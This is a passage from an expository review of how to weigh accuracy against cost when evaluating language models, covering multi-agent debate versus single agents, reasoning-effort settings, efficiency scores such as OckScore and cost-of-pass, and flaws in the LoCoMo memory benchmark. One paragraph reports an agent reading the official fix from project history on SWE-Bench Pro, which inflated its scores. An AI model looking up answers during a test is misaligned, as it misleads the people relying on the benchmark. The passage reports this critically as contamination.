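Tran and Kiela (April 2026) repeated this kind of test with reasoning models in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They used "multi-hop" questions, whose answers depend on several facts in a chain. A single agent could use the whole budget of thinking tokens in one call, while the members of a team had to share it.

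They begin with a theoretical argument. Let C be everything a single agent can see, Y the right answer, and M the messages that a team passes on. The team writes M from C, so M can't contain any information about Y that C lacks. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. It follows that the best possible guess from C is at least as good as the best possible guess from M. If some rule turned the messages into better answers, a reader with the full context could write the same messages and then apply the same rule.

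The argument is correct, but it applies to a perfect reader. A model may fail to solve a hard math problem even though the problem contains everything needed to determine the answer. More computation can then help, and exchanging messages is one way to use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem but warns that it doesn't imply voting beats debate at equal tokens, which only an experiment can settle.

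Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In the "sequential" team, a planner splits the question into steps and workers solve them in order. In the "roles" team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic work in parallel. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticize each other. A final agent combines the results in every case. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions:

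| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

At the lowest cap, 100 tokens, teams do much better than the single agent, so testing only that cap would have been misleading. The models barely reason at 100 tokens, and the budget counts thinking but not messages, so a team may be able to do some of its reasoning in its messages. The single agent has its clearest lead at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. From 5,000 tokens up, debate and roles are within about a point of it, so "match" describes those results better than "outperform", the word in the paper's title.

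One exception was on MuSiQue, the harder set of questions, where debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the standard single agent by 3 to 5 points at every cap from 500 tokens up. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, the gap shrank by more than half on average.

Methods with the same token cap can still use different numbers of tokens. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible thinking per question when run as a single agent, and about twice that when run as a sequential team. The single agent was still more accurate, with 33% correct against 29%, so the difference in token use can't explain its lead.

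The theory assumes that a single agent makes good use of its whole context. To see what happens when it doesn't, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B in four ways and compared a single agent with the sequential team at 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens caused a similar but weaker reversal. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept at least a small lead even at the heaviest setting.

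Irrelevant sentences are the most realistic of the four, because real documents contain many of them and rarely consist mostly of random words. So the test suggests that the single agent keeps its advantage under ordinary noise. It doesn't cover tasks that require tools, or collections of documents with hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a model is more likely to overlook something.

### When several agents do better

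Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. Besides voting and debate, they tested "mixture-of-agents", in which several copies of a model answer, the next layer of copies reads all the answers and writes new ones, and a last copy combines them.

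| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 64.3% |
| Voting | 68.7% |
| Debate | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% |

With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move each score by almost 3 points. The researchers also picked the best of many configurations using the same questions, which favors methods with more settings to try. Debate's 1.3-point lead over voting is therefore too small to be good evidence that debate is better. The evidence for mixture-of-agents is stronger, because it beat voting across a range of budgets and kept improving after voting leveled off.

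The choice of budget may explain part of the disagreement with other studies. Wunderlich and colleagues matched methods on estimated running time, including the time to fetch the model's weights. A model reads many tokens per fetch, so reading other agents' answers adds little time. Reading those answers takes up a much larger share of the budget when researchers match total tokens instead.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, a paper from October 2026, offer a theory of when reading is worth it. They assume that each agent has a window of W tokens for reading and writing together. If the question has q tokens, there are n agents, each message has m tokens and fixed text takes c, an agent in a debate has this much room left to think:

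g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

An agent in a vote reads no messages, so it has more room, g₀ = W − q − c. The chance that one agent is right depends on its room. Nguyen and colleagues write it as p × φ(g), where p is the accuracy with unlimited room and φ rises from 0 to 1 as the room grows. Reading other agents' answers might also raise p by some amount d. Debate can beat voting with the same number of agents only if

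d × φ(g) > p × (φ(g₀) − φ(g))

The left side is the benefit of reading, and the right side is what the agent loses by having less room to think.

Suppose p is 0.8, the question has 200 tokens, and four agents write messages of 300 tokens each. We use the paper's formula for φ, gᵏ / (gᵏ + hᵏ), with k = 2 and h = 600, so an agent with 600 tokens of room reaches half its best accuracy. We ignore the fixed text. In a window of 2,000 tokens, a debating agent has 900 tokens left and a voting agent has 1,800. Reading the other agents' messages would have to raise p by 24 points, to more than 100%, so debate can't beat voting. In a window of 8,000 tokens, a gain of about 0.13 points is enough.

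Nguyen and colleagues compared voting with debate on math, knowledge and commonsense questions, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They tested 980 combinations of model, task, window size and number of agents. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. On grade-school math with Qwen2.5-7B, voting led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens and by less than 1 point with a window of 6,000.

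Current models have much larger windows than that, so the severe losses will occur only when someone sets a tight limit to save money. If each agent has its own thinking budget that doesn't shrink as it reads more, the theory no longer predicts any loss. The results for large windows are more useful to an ordinary user. In those results, debate was about as accurate as voting but still had to process the extra messages. Direct measurements of d were small and sometimes negative.

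In *From Debate to Equilibrium*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to adjust how three copies of a model answer, so that the copies could coordinate without reading one another's work. A fourth copy gives them a short strategy and combines their answers. On MATH with Llama 3.1 70B, this system got 81.5% of questions right with 1,630 tokens per question. A vote over 64 answers got 67.4% with 11,917 tokens, and debate got 71.6% with 2,155. The system was more accurate than voting with about a seventh of the tokens, which is strong evidence for a real gain on that benchmark. But the token counts leave out training, which a user would have to do before getting any benefit.

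Whether agents gain from reading each other may also depend on how good they are to start with. Suppose that in each round of debate a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the share changes by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is positive only if p is below a / (a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, debate helps agents that are right less than 60% of the time and harms better ones. Real agents are more likely to change their minds when most of the others disagree with them, so a and b aren't really constant.

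Kim and colleagues derived a similar rule from 260 configurations of agents working without a user. Under their rule, using a team of agents helps when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurts when it succeeds on more. Yang and Shi tested this rule on agents that talked with a simulated customer about flights, purchases or phone problems. The team had one agent to plan and talk, one to use the database and one to check company policy.

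The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and subject, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. With no budget limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the team was seriously handicapped, because the planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools and the database agent made only about a quarter of the ordered changes exactly as written. The results show that this team was a bad choice, but are weaker evidence about better teams. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a different experiment, in which a team with two to three times the computation only tied a single agent, at 73.9%.

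In nearly all of these tests, every agent could have had the same information. Messages are more valuable when agents hold different evidence. As an extreme example, suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must decide whether the number of heads is odd. Any two tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on tasks with evidence split among the agents, and it scored below random guessing among the four choices. The models apparently couldn't combine their evidence at all, so we can learn little from this result about how much a more capable team would gain.

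### Models with adjustable effort

A reasoning model with several effort settings is a choice of several accuracies at different costs. Comparing two models at one setting each can therefore mislead. In this invented example, the curves cross:

| Effort | Model A | Cost of A | Model B | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.01 | 74% | $0.03 |
| Medium | 78% | $0.03 | 77% | $0.04 |
| High | 80% | $0.10 | 81% | $0.06 |

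At high effort, model B is more accurate and cheaper than model A. But on a budget of $0.03 per question, A is more accurate, at 78% to B's 74%, which a comparison at high effort alone would not show.

Published comparisons often mix effort settings. OckBench, for instance, compared GPT-5.4 at medium effort with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its highest setting. Using each model's default doesn't solve the problem, because defaults differ. According to *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026), when a request doesn't name a level, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use medium effort, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 use high.

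Moon also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026, five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. The two should be equivalent, according to Anthropic's documentation. But setting effort to high cost 15% more per answer, $0.080 against $0.070, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Accuracy was 92.7% with the setting and 91.3% without it, a difference well within chance. It isn't clear why the costs differed. The request with the setting went first in each pair, and the test had only 30 problems. Until someone explains the gap, a 15% cost difference in a test of this size is weak evidence that two effort levels really differ in cost.

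Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, measured what the higher settings add. Their efficiency score divides the gain in accuracy by the growth in generated tokens, so the growth in the last column follows from the scores they report:

| Model | Benchmark | Change in effort | Accuracy (points) | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | 2.3× |
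| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | 5.9× |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | 3.3× |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | High to extra high | +0.3 | 1.7× |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | High to extra high | +1.3 | 1.7× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to max | −1.7 | 2.7× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to max | +2.4 | 1.6× |

Wani and colleagues interpret the two declines as overthinking, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a drop of 1.7 points is about three questions and could easily be chance. The gain on AIME is less than one problem. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions, so its gain of 1.5 points is probably real, but it took almost six times as many tokens. The table supports the claim that the highest settings add little accuracy for the extra tokens they use, but it doesn't show that they make a model worse.

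Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at their various effort levels on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and two sets of agent tasks. They measured waste on the tasks that a model solved at every level, where more effort can't add successes. In the worst case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, raising effort from low to extra high multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.

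On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Much of the increase came from input tokens, because the agent made 28 calls instead of 15 and reread its growing history each time. Turning reasoning off can also be expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

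Agents also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When its effort was raised from high to extra high, GPT-5.6 Sol gained five Terminal-Bench tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. But each agent ran only once per task at each effort level. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as expected by chance. HAL also found lower accuracy at higher effort in most of its runs.

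Some of the apparent gains from higher effort came from the model looking up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

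A fixed level wastes money on easy tasks, so Sun and colleagues tried starting at the lowest level and moving to the highest only if an outside check rejected the result. Compared with always using the highest level, this cut the typical model's cost by 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of tasks instead of 83.0% and cost 17% less, but four of the eight models cost more.

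The savings can be larger if the user's time counts. Sun and colleagues add the cost of waiting to the bill, using the average US wage of $33.54 an hour:

full cost = bill + 33.54 × N / (3,600 × s)

where N is the number of generated tokens and s is the number generated per second. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, starting low saved 4.8% of the bill but 19.5% of the full cost. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, which is unlikely for long tasks.

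Starting low requires a reliable way to check answers, which many users don't have. On AIME and GPQA, checking an answer means already knowing the right one. The budgets are also unequal in one important respect, because starting low gives the model a second attempt after a failure, while a fixed level gives it only one attempt. A fairer baseline would allow retries at the fixed level too, as Kapoor and colleagues did with their simple baselines on HumanEval.

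## Ways to combine accuracy and cost

Tests at several budgets produce a list of accuracies and costs from which someone still has to choose. In the running example, full context gets 80% of the questions right at $0.0110 per question, compression gets 78% at $0.0070, and retrieval gets 76% at $0.0025. A careful reviewer can rule out the methods that are clearly worse and leave the rest to the user. Ranking the remaining methods requires combining accuracy and cost into one number, which means deciding how much accuracy is worth.

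### The Pareto frontier and its convex hull

One method dominates another if it is more accurate and costs no more, or if it costs less and is at least as accurate. The Pareto frontier consists of the methods that no other method dominates. All three methods in the running example are on the frontier.

A team doesn't have to use the same method for every question, though. If it sends a randomly chosen share x of its questions to full context and the rest to retrieval, the averages are

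cost = (1 − x) × $0.0025 + x × $0.0110

accuracy = (1 − x) × 76% + x × 80%

On a chart of accuracy against cost, these mixtures form a straight line between the two methods. With x at 53%, the mixture costs $0.007, the same as compression, and gets 78.1% right, compared with 78% for compression. The convex hull is the upper edge of all the points the team can reach by using the methods alone or mixing them. Here it is the line from retrieval to full context, and compression lies just below it.

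The price of each additional correct answer leads to the same result. Moving from retrieval to compression costs $0.0045 for 2 points, or $0.225 per additional correct answer. Moving from compression to full context costs $0.0040 for another 2 points, or $0.20 per additional correct answer. If all three methods were on the hull, this price would rise at each step. Because it falls, anyone willing to pay for compression should also be willing to pay for full context.

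A gap of 0.1 points is far too small to tell from chance, but real gaps can be larger. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put 570 MMLU questions to four models in seven tones, from flattering to threatening, and repeated each test ten times. Three of the tones with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these averages:

| Tone | Correct | Output tokens |
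|---|---|---|
| Rude | 87.65% | 725 |
| Very rude | 87.74% | 798 |
| Neutral | 90.12% | 800 |

By the paper's definition, all three tones are on the frontier, although its list of efficient tones leaves out "very rude". That tone is on the frontier only because it used three fewer tokens than the neutral one. A mixture of rude and neutral prompts with the same average length as the very rude prompts would get 90.0% right, over 2 points more than the very rude prompts did.

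Mixing methods is realistic for a service that answers thousands of similar questions and cares about the total bill and the overall accuracy. It makes little sense for a single important question, or for a company that has promised all its customers the same quality. The team also has to maintain both methods, and splitting the traffic can raise the price of each. For example, if only half the questions go to full context, fewer questions share each cached set of documents.

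The line between two models on a plot of accuracy against cost is also a useful baseline for routing. Choosing between the models at random can reach any point on the line, by varying how often each is chosen, so a router has to do better than the line to be worth building.

### Correct answers per token

The simplest single number is a ratio:

token efficiency = share of correct answers / average output tokens

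Accuracy divided by output tokens per problem, multiplied by 100,000, gives the number of correct answers per 100,000 output tokens. A model can do well on this measure by writing very little. In the OckBench results of Du and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved 86% of the problems using 4,692 tokens per problem, or 18 correct answers per 100,000 tokens. With reasoning turned off, it solved 26% using 260 tokens per problem, or 100 correct answers per 100,000 tokens. The second setting scores over five times as high even though it gets about three quarters of the problems wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ratio is highest for the rude tone, the least accurate of the seven tones.

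The score also depends on how results are averaged across questions. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, divide the total number of correct answers by the total number of tokens. They advise against averaging the ratios for each question, because a few lucky short answers can dominate the result. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 100 tokens and another in 10,000. Dividing the totals gives about 20 correct answers per 100,000 tokens, while averaging the two ratios gives 505.

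*From Long to Short* (Han, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) divides accuracy by an adjusted length that penalizes wrong answers. A correct answer counts at its own length, and a wrong one counts as γ times the length of the longest wrong answer, with γ greater than 1. The paper tests this measure on EDIT, its method for finding short solutions by gradually tightening a limit on the number of reasoning steps. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B got 30.2% right with an ordinary prompt and 52.4% with EDIT. The average length barely changed, from 110 tokens to 108, but the adjusted length fell from 2,283 to 824, reflecting the difference in accuracy.

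The adjustment also has problems. Someone has to choose γ, and one very long answer raises the penalty for every mistake. EDIT generates 64 answers per question and selects one, while the ordinary prompt generates only one. The lengths include only the selected answer, so they leave out most of EDIT's computation.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets the user say how much accuracy matters. Kumar and Dobariya first rescale both measures so that the best option in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then calculate

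utility = w × rescaled accuracy + (1 − w) × rescaled token efficiency

where w is the weight on accuracy and fewer tokens count as more efficient. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rude tone has the highest utility at w = 0.25 and the neutral tone at w = 0.5. From the paper's numbers, the switch comes at about 0.26. Few users could say whether their own weight is above or below that, because w has no meaning outside the formula.

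Rescaling also makes the result depend on which other options are in the comparison. These are the utilities for the running example at w = 0.5, using dollars instead of tokens:

| Methods compared | Full context | Compression | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| With a fourth that gets 60% for $0.011 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| With a fourth that gets 80% for $0.050 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

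Full context dominates both of the added methods, so nobody should choose either one. Yet adding the first makes retrieval the clear winner, and adding the second makes full context the winner. A researcher can therefore get a preferred result by choosing which dominated method to include in the comparison.

Even on a fixed scale, a method below the hull never ranks first under a weighted sum, because every point of accuracy counts the same. This doesn't matter if the team can mix methods. If it can't mix them and has a firm limit of $0.008 per question, compression is its best choice, even though no weight would rank it first.

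### OckScore

Du and colleagues designed OckScore to avoid rewarding short wrong answers. It starts from accuracy in percentage points and subtracts a penalty for length:

OckScore = accuracy − λ × ln(T / C + 1)

T is the average number of output tokens, C is 10,000 and λ is 10. GPT-5.5 without reasoning now scores 25.7, near the bottom of the 37 settings tested, and GPT-5.5 at medium effort is first with 82.2. Because of the logarithm, each additional token lowers the score by less than the one before. Doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.9 points and doubling it from 20,000 to 40,000 lowers it by 5.1, but no doubling can lower it by more than 6.9.

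The choice of λ is hard to justify. Du and colleagues fitted a curve to the frontier of their own results and got a λ of about 20. They also listed 22 pairs of related models in which they expected the newer or larger one to rank higher, and values between 2 and 6 matched these expectations best. They chose 10, which ranks 19 of the 22 pairs as expected. Because these expectations helped to set λ, the score can't be independent evidence that newer and larger models reason more efficiently.

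The full ranking changes little for values of λ between 5 and 15, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.88 against the published order. But first place changes if λ is below about 8.7, when GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, which solved 90% of the problems with 13,271 tokens per problem, overtakes the medium setting.

Du and colleagues say that a long correct answer should rank above a short wrong one, but average OckScores don't guarantee this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 82.5% of the 200 problems and scores 60.1, while GPT-5.5 at low effort solved only 75% and scores 73.5. OckScore also ignores prices, so it puts DeepSeek-V4-Flash 19 points below GPT-5.4 at medium effort, although Flash was cheaper and no less accurate. Someone who pays by the token should prefer Flash, unless the long wait is a problem.

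### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure efficiency in dollars. If one attempt at a problem costs C and succeeds with probability R, then

cost-of-pass = C / R

The user always pays for the first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − R, for a third with probability (1 − R)², and so on. These terms add up to 1/R attempts on average. Applied to the averages in the running example, the formula gives:

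| Method | Cost per question | Correct | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | $0.0110 | 80% | $0.0138 |
| Compression | $0.0070 | 78% | $0.0090 |
| Retrieval | $0.0025 | 76% | $0.0033 |

Retrieval has by far the lowest cost per correct answer. This is the right measure for a team that has more questions than it can afford to answer and doesn't mind which ones it solves. It is much less useful when a fixed set of questions all need answers. On the 1,000 questions in the example, full context gets 40 more right than retrieval and costs $8.50 more, or $0.2125 for each additional correct answer. That is about 15 times full context's average of $0.0138 per correct answer.

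Cost per correct answer can favor a much weaker model. In a pilot test in *TimeStampEval* (2025), a search benchmark, GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest, at $0.037, compared with $0.090 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing each model's total cost by its cost per correct answer gives only about three correct answers for GPT-4.1 nano and about nine for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Cost-of-pass assumes that attempts are independent, so that a failure doesn't make the next failure more likely. In the running example, retrieval may fail because the search misses the right passage, and an identical search will miss it again. If retrieval always solves 76% of the questions and never solves the others, a correct answer costs $0.0025 on the first group and can't be obtained on the second, so the figure of $0.0033 is wrong for both.

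Erol and colleagues therefore run each problem several times, calculate C/R for each problem and average the results. If a model solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, dividing C by its overall accuracy of 50% gives a cost of 2C, while averaging C/R over the problems gives 5.6C.

For a problem the model never solves, the cost is infinite. To keep the average finite, Erol and colleagues let a human expert take over whenever that is cheaper. On AIME 2024, the expected cost per problem was $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert, and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini and an expert. A call to GPT-4o costs very little, so most of the $14.01 must be the expert's pay. That figure therefore depends heavily on the estimates of the expert's wage and working time. The calculation also assumes that the buyer knows in advance which problems the model can't solve.

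### Recognizing a correct answer

Retrying until an answer is right, like starting at low effort, works only if the user can check the answers.

When a free and reliable check exists, the best plan for the running example combines two of the three methods. The team can try retrieval first and use full context only for the 24% of questions that retrieval gets wrong. This costs $0.0025 + 0.24 × $0.0110, or about $0.0051 per question, which is less than compression costs. It solves every question that either method solves alone, so it gets at least 80% right and is at least as accurate as full context.

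If checking an answer costs k, the cost per correct answer becomes (C + k) / R. When a person checks the answers, k can easily exceed the cost of the model. Retrieval and full context cost the same per correct answer when k is about $0.16, which pays for 17 seconds of work at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. If checking takes longer than that, full context costs less per correct answer because it produces fewer wrong answers to check.

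Erol and colleagues report that voting among three or four answers didn't lower the cost-of-pass on any of their six sets of problems. This follows from the definition of cost-of-pass, so it isn't evidence against voting. A vote among k answers can be right only if at least one of them is right, which has probability at most kR. If k answers cost k times as much as one, the cost-of-pass of the vote is at least kC/(kR), which equals C/R, the cost-of-pass of a single answer. Cost-of-pass also assumes that people can recognize the right answer, and they vote because they can't.

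*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a case where voting was the better plan. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, and the system voted on each move. The paper's cost estimates cover only models that get a single step right more than half the time, so that extra votes help. A reasoning model with a higher price per token would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini with voting, even if it had never made an error.

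### What a right answer is worth

Most users take the first answer they get. To choose a method for them, suppose a right answer is worth V dollars and a wrong one causes a loss of L. A method with accuracy p and cost c then has an average net value per question of

pV − (1 − p)L − c

Turning a wrong answer into a right one gains V and avoids L, so the more expensive of two methods is better only if

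V + L > difference in cost / difference in accuracy

For full context and retrieval, the right-hand side is $0.0085 / 0.04, or about $0.21. At the same wage as before, that is 23 seconds of work. Full context is worth its price if a wrong answer takes up over 23 seconds more of an employee's time than a right one.

The threshold is also the price of each additional correct answer when moving along the hull. Compression is never the best choice, because V + L would have to be both above $0.225 and below $0.20.

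Whether to use a model at all depends separately on V, the value of a right answer, and L, the loss from a wrong one. If V is $0.10 and L is $0.50, full context is better than retrieval but still loses about three cents per question, so the team would be better off not using a model.

The same formula can include waiting time. In the running example, full context takes an estimated 0.85 seconds longer than retrieval. If an employee does nothing else in that time, the wait costs about $0.008, and the threshold roughly doubles to $0.41.

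Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a dollar price on mistakes, added waiting and declining to answer, and use these prices to score each model with a single number. On difficult MATH questions, reasoning models were the better choice when a mistake cost more than $0.01. They conclude that people should usually use the most powerful model available for meaningful work, because mistakes cost far more than the model does.

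That advice is sound where the stronger model is clearly more accurate, as on hard math, but the threshold rises as the gap in accuracy shrinks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the kind of tasks that researchers pay online participants to do. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 78% right for $0.03 per task, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.5% right for less than $0.25. If these are the costs of a single attempt, the threshold for V + L above which the stronger models are worth using is at most $4.90. Mistakes at work can easily cost more or less than that.

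### Completion, correctness and length

A low number of correct answers per token can have several causes. A model may run out of room before it answers, finish with a wrong answer, or write far more than it needs to. In February 2026, Kaiser and colleagues proposed splitting the measure into these parts:

token efficiency = completion rate × correctness / average output tokens

The completion rate is the share of questions on which the model finishes within the token limit. Correctness is the share of finished answers that are right. Evaluators already record all of this, so the method works for closed models too.

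The main test was CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles that describe several people, change their attributes step by step and ask about one person at the end. Each model had 32,768 tokens for the puzzle and its answer together. Four of the 25 models look much alike on correct answers per 100,000 tokens:

| Model | Correct per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy | Completed | Correct if completed | Average tokens |
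|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5.93 | 46% | 100% | 46% | 7,792 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5.91 | 59% | 94% | 63% | 9,935 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.30 | 21% | 100% | 21% | 3,949 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.21 | 75% | 77% | 97% | 14,416 |

Qwen3-1.7B always finishes, but most of its answers are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost always right when it finishes, but it reaches the token limit first on nearly a quarter of the puzzles. When it finishes, it is 4.6 times as likely as Qwen3-1.7B to be right, but it finishes less often and writes 3.7 times as much, so the differences almost cancel. A higher token limit or shorter reasoning might help Gemini a great deal, while Qwen3-1.7B needs to reason better.

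The 97% figure probably overstates how well Gemini does, because the puzzles it didn't finish are likely harder than those it finished. Its completion rate also depends on the limit, which Kaiser and colleagues set to suit the model with the smallest capacity.

They split length further where they can estimate how much work a question requires, for example from the number of steps in the reference solution to a math problem. Average length is then

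average work × average tokens per unit of work × κ

where κ is above 1 if a model uses more tokens per unit of work on the larger problems. On CogniLoad, tokens per unit of work ranged from 14 to 127 across the models, and this explained most of the differences in length. κ was below 1 for every model, perhaps partly because the token limit cuts off the longest answers.

The measure counts only output tokens, and Kaiser and colleagues found that ranking by running time or GPU hours can give a different order. The same split works equally well with dollars. The cost per correct answer is the average cost divided by the product of the completion rate and correctness.

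### When a single score is useful

An automatic search or a training run needs a single number to optimize. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward that combines correctness and length. In one version, a correct answer gets a bonus for the passages the model wrote with the most confidence and, if the whole answer exceeds a length limit, a penalty for the other passages. Wrong answers get neither adjustment, so shortening a wrong answer doesn't raise its reward.

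Across four math benchmarks, this version cut the average output of Qwen-8B from 6,252 tokens to 2,313 and raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3%. For the smaller Qwen-0.6B, average output fell from 5,890 tokens to 1,806, but accuracy also fell, from 40.7% to 36.3%. Training on a combined reward doesn't guarantee that both accuracy and output length improve, so researchers still need to report them separately.

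Completion rates would help here as well. The tests capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and the original Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME. Many of its answers must have reached or nearly reached the limit, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from more answers finishing within it.

A single score is also convenient for a leaderboard, since readers want to know which model is best. But the ranking holds only for users who trade accuracy against cost at the rate built into the score. A student checking homework and a company answering legal questions have very different values of V + L, so no fixed weight suits both. A score in dollars at least uses a weight that users can estimate.

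For users with a fixed budget, Han and colleagues instead plot the share of questions that a method answers correctly within each token limit. Readers can then compare methods at their own limit.

Readers also can't recover a method's accuracy and cost from a single combined score. A model could get an OckScore of 60 by getting 60% right with almost no tokens or 84% right with 100,000 tokens per answer. If a paper reports accuracy, completion rate and cost for each method, readers can draw the frontier themselves and apply their own value of V + L.

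## Results obtained under different settings: the case of memory systems

In the running example, all three methods answer the same questions with the same model and are marked the same way. Published results are seldom this comparable. A reader comparing two methods often has to take one score from the first method's paper and the other from a rival method's paper, and the two tests may differ more than the methods do.

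Memory systems are a good case because so many papers use the same benchmark. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 such systems and found that 29 were evaluated on LoCoMo. All 52 papers reported accuracy, but only 11 reported any measure of efficiency.

### The LoCoMo benchmark

LoCoMo contains ten long conversations, which people and language models produced together. In each one, two speakers chat about their lives. *AMA* (2026) gives averages of 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens per conversation. The 1,986 questions fall into five categories:

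| Category | Questions | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | One fact from one session |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Facts from several sessions |
| Temporal | 321 | Working out dates or the order of events |
| Open-domain | 96 | The conversation plus general knowledge |
| Adversarial | 446 | Noticing that the question has a false premise |

Most papers leave out the adversarial questions. *Memori* (2026), for example, omits them to stay comparable with earlier results. *MemRefine* (2026) keeps them and reports a token F1 of 28.3% for the memory system Mem0. Its category scores imply that Mem0 would score about 31.5% without those questions.

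Papers also describe the dataset differently. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations of about 300 turns each, and *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) gives an average length of 9,000 tokens. The ten conversations in common use average 588 turns. The 300-turn and 9,000-token figures probably come from an earlier, larger collection, so they are a poor basis for estimating the cost of putting a whole conversation into the prompt.

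Some of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *DolphinBench*, cite an audit by Penfield Labs that found errors in 99 of the 1,540 non-adversarial answers, or 6.4%. With a strict judge, a system that got everything right would score 93.6%. But many papers use a more lenient judge, with a prompt from Mem0's developers that asks it to be generous and accept any answer that touches on the same topic as the reference. Penfield Labs also found that one judge configuration accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic. A LoCoMo score above 90% may therefore reflect generous marking as well as good memory.

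### One system, many scores

Mem0 is a memory system made by a company of the same name. In the classic version, a language model extracts facts from each new batch of messages and decides whether to add them to a store, update or delete older facts, or do nothing. When a question arrives, the system searches the store for the most similar facts and passes them to the model that answers.

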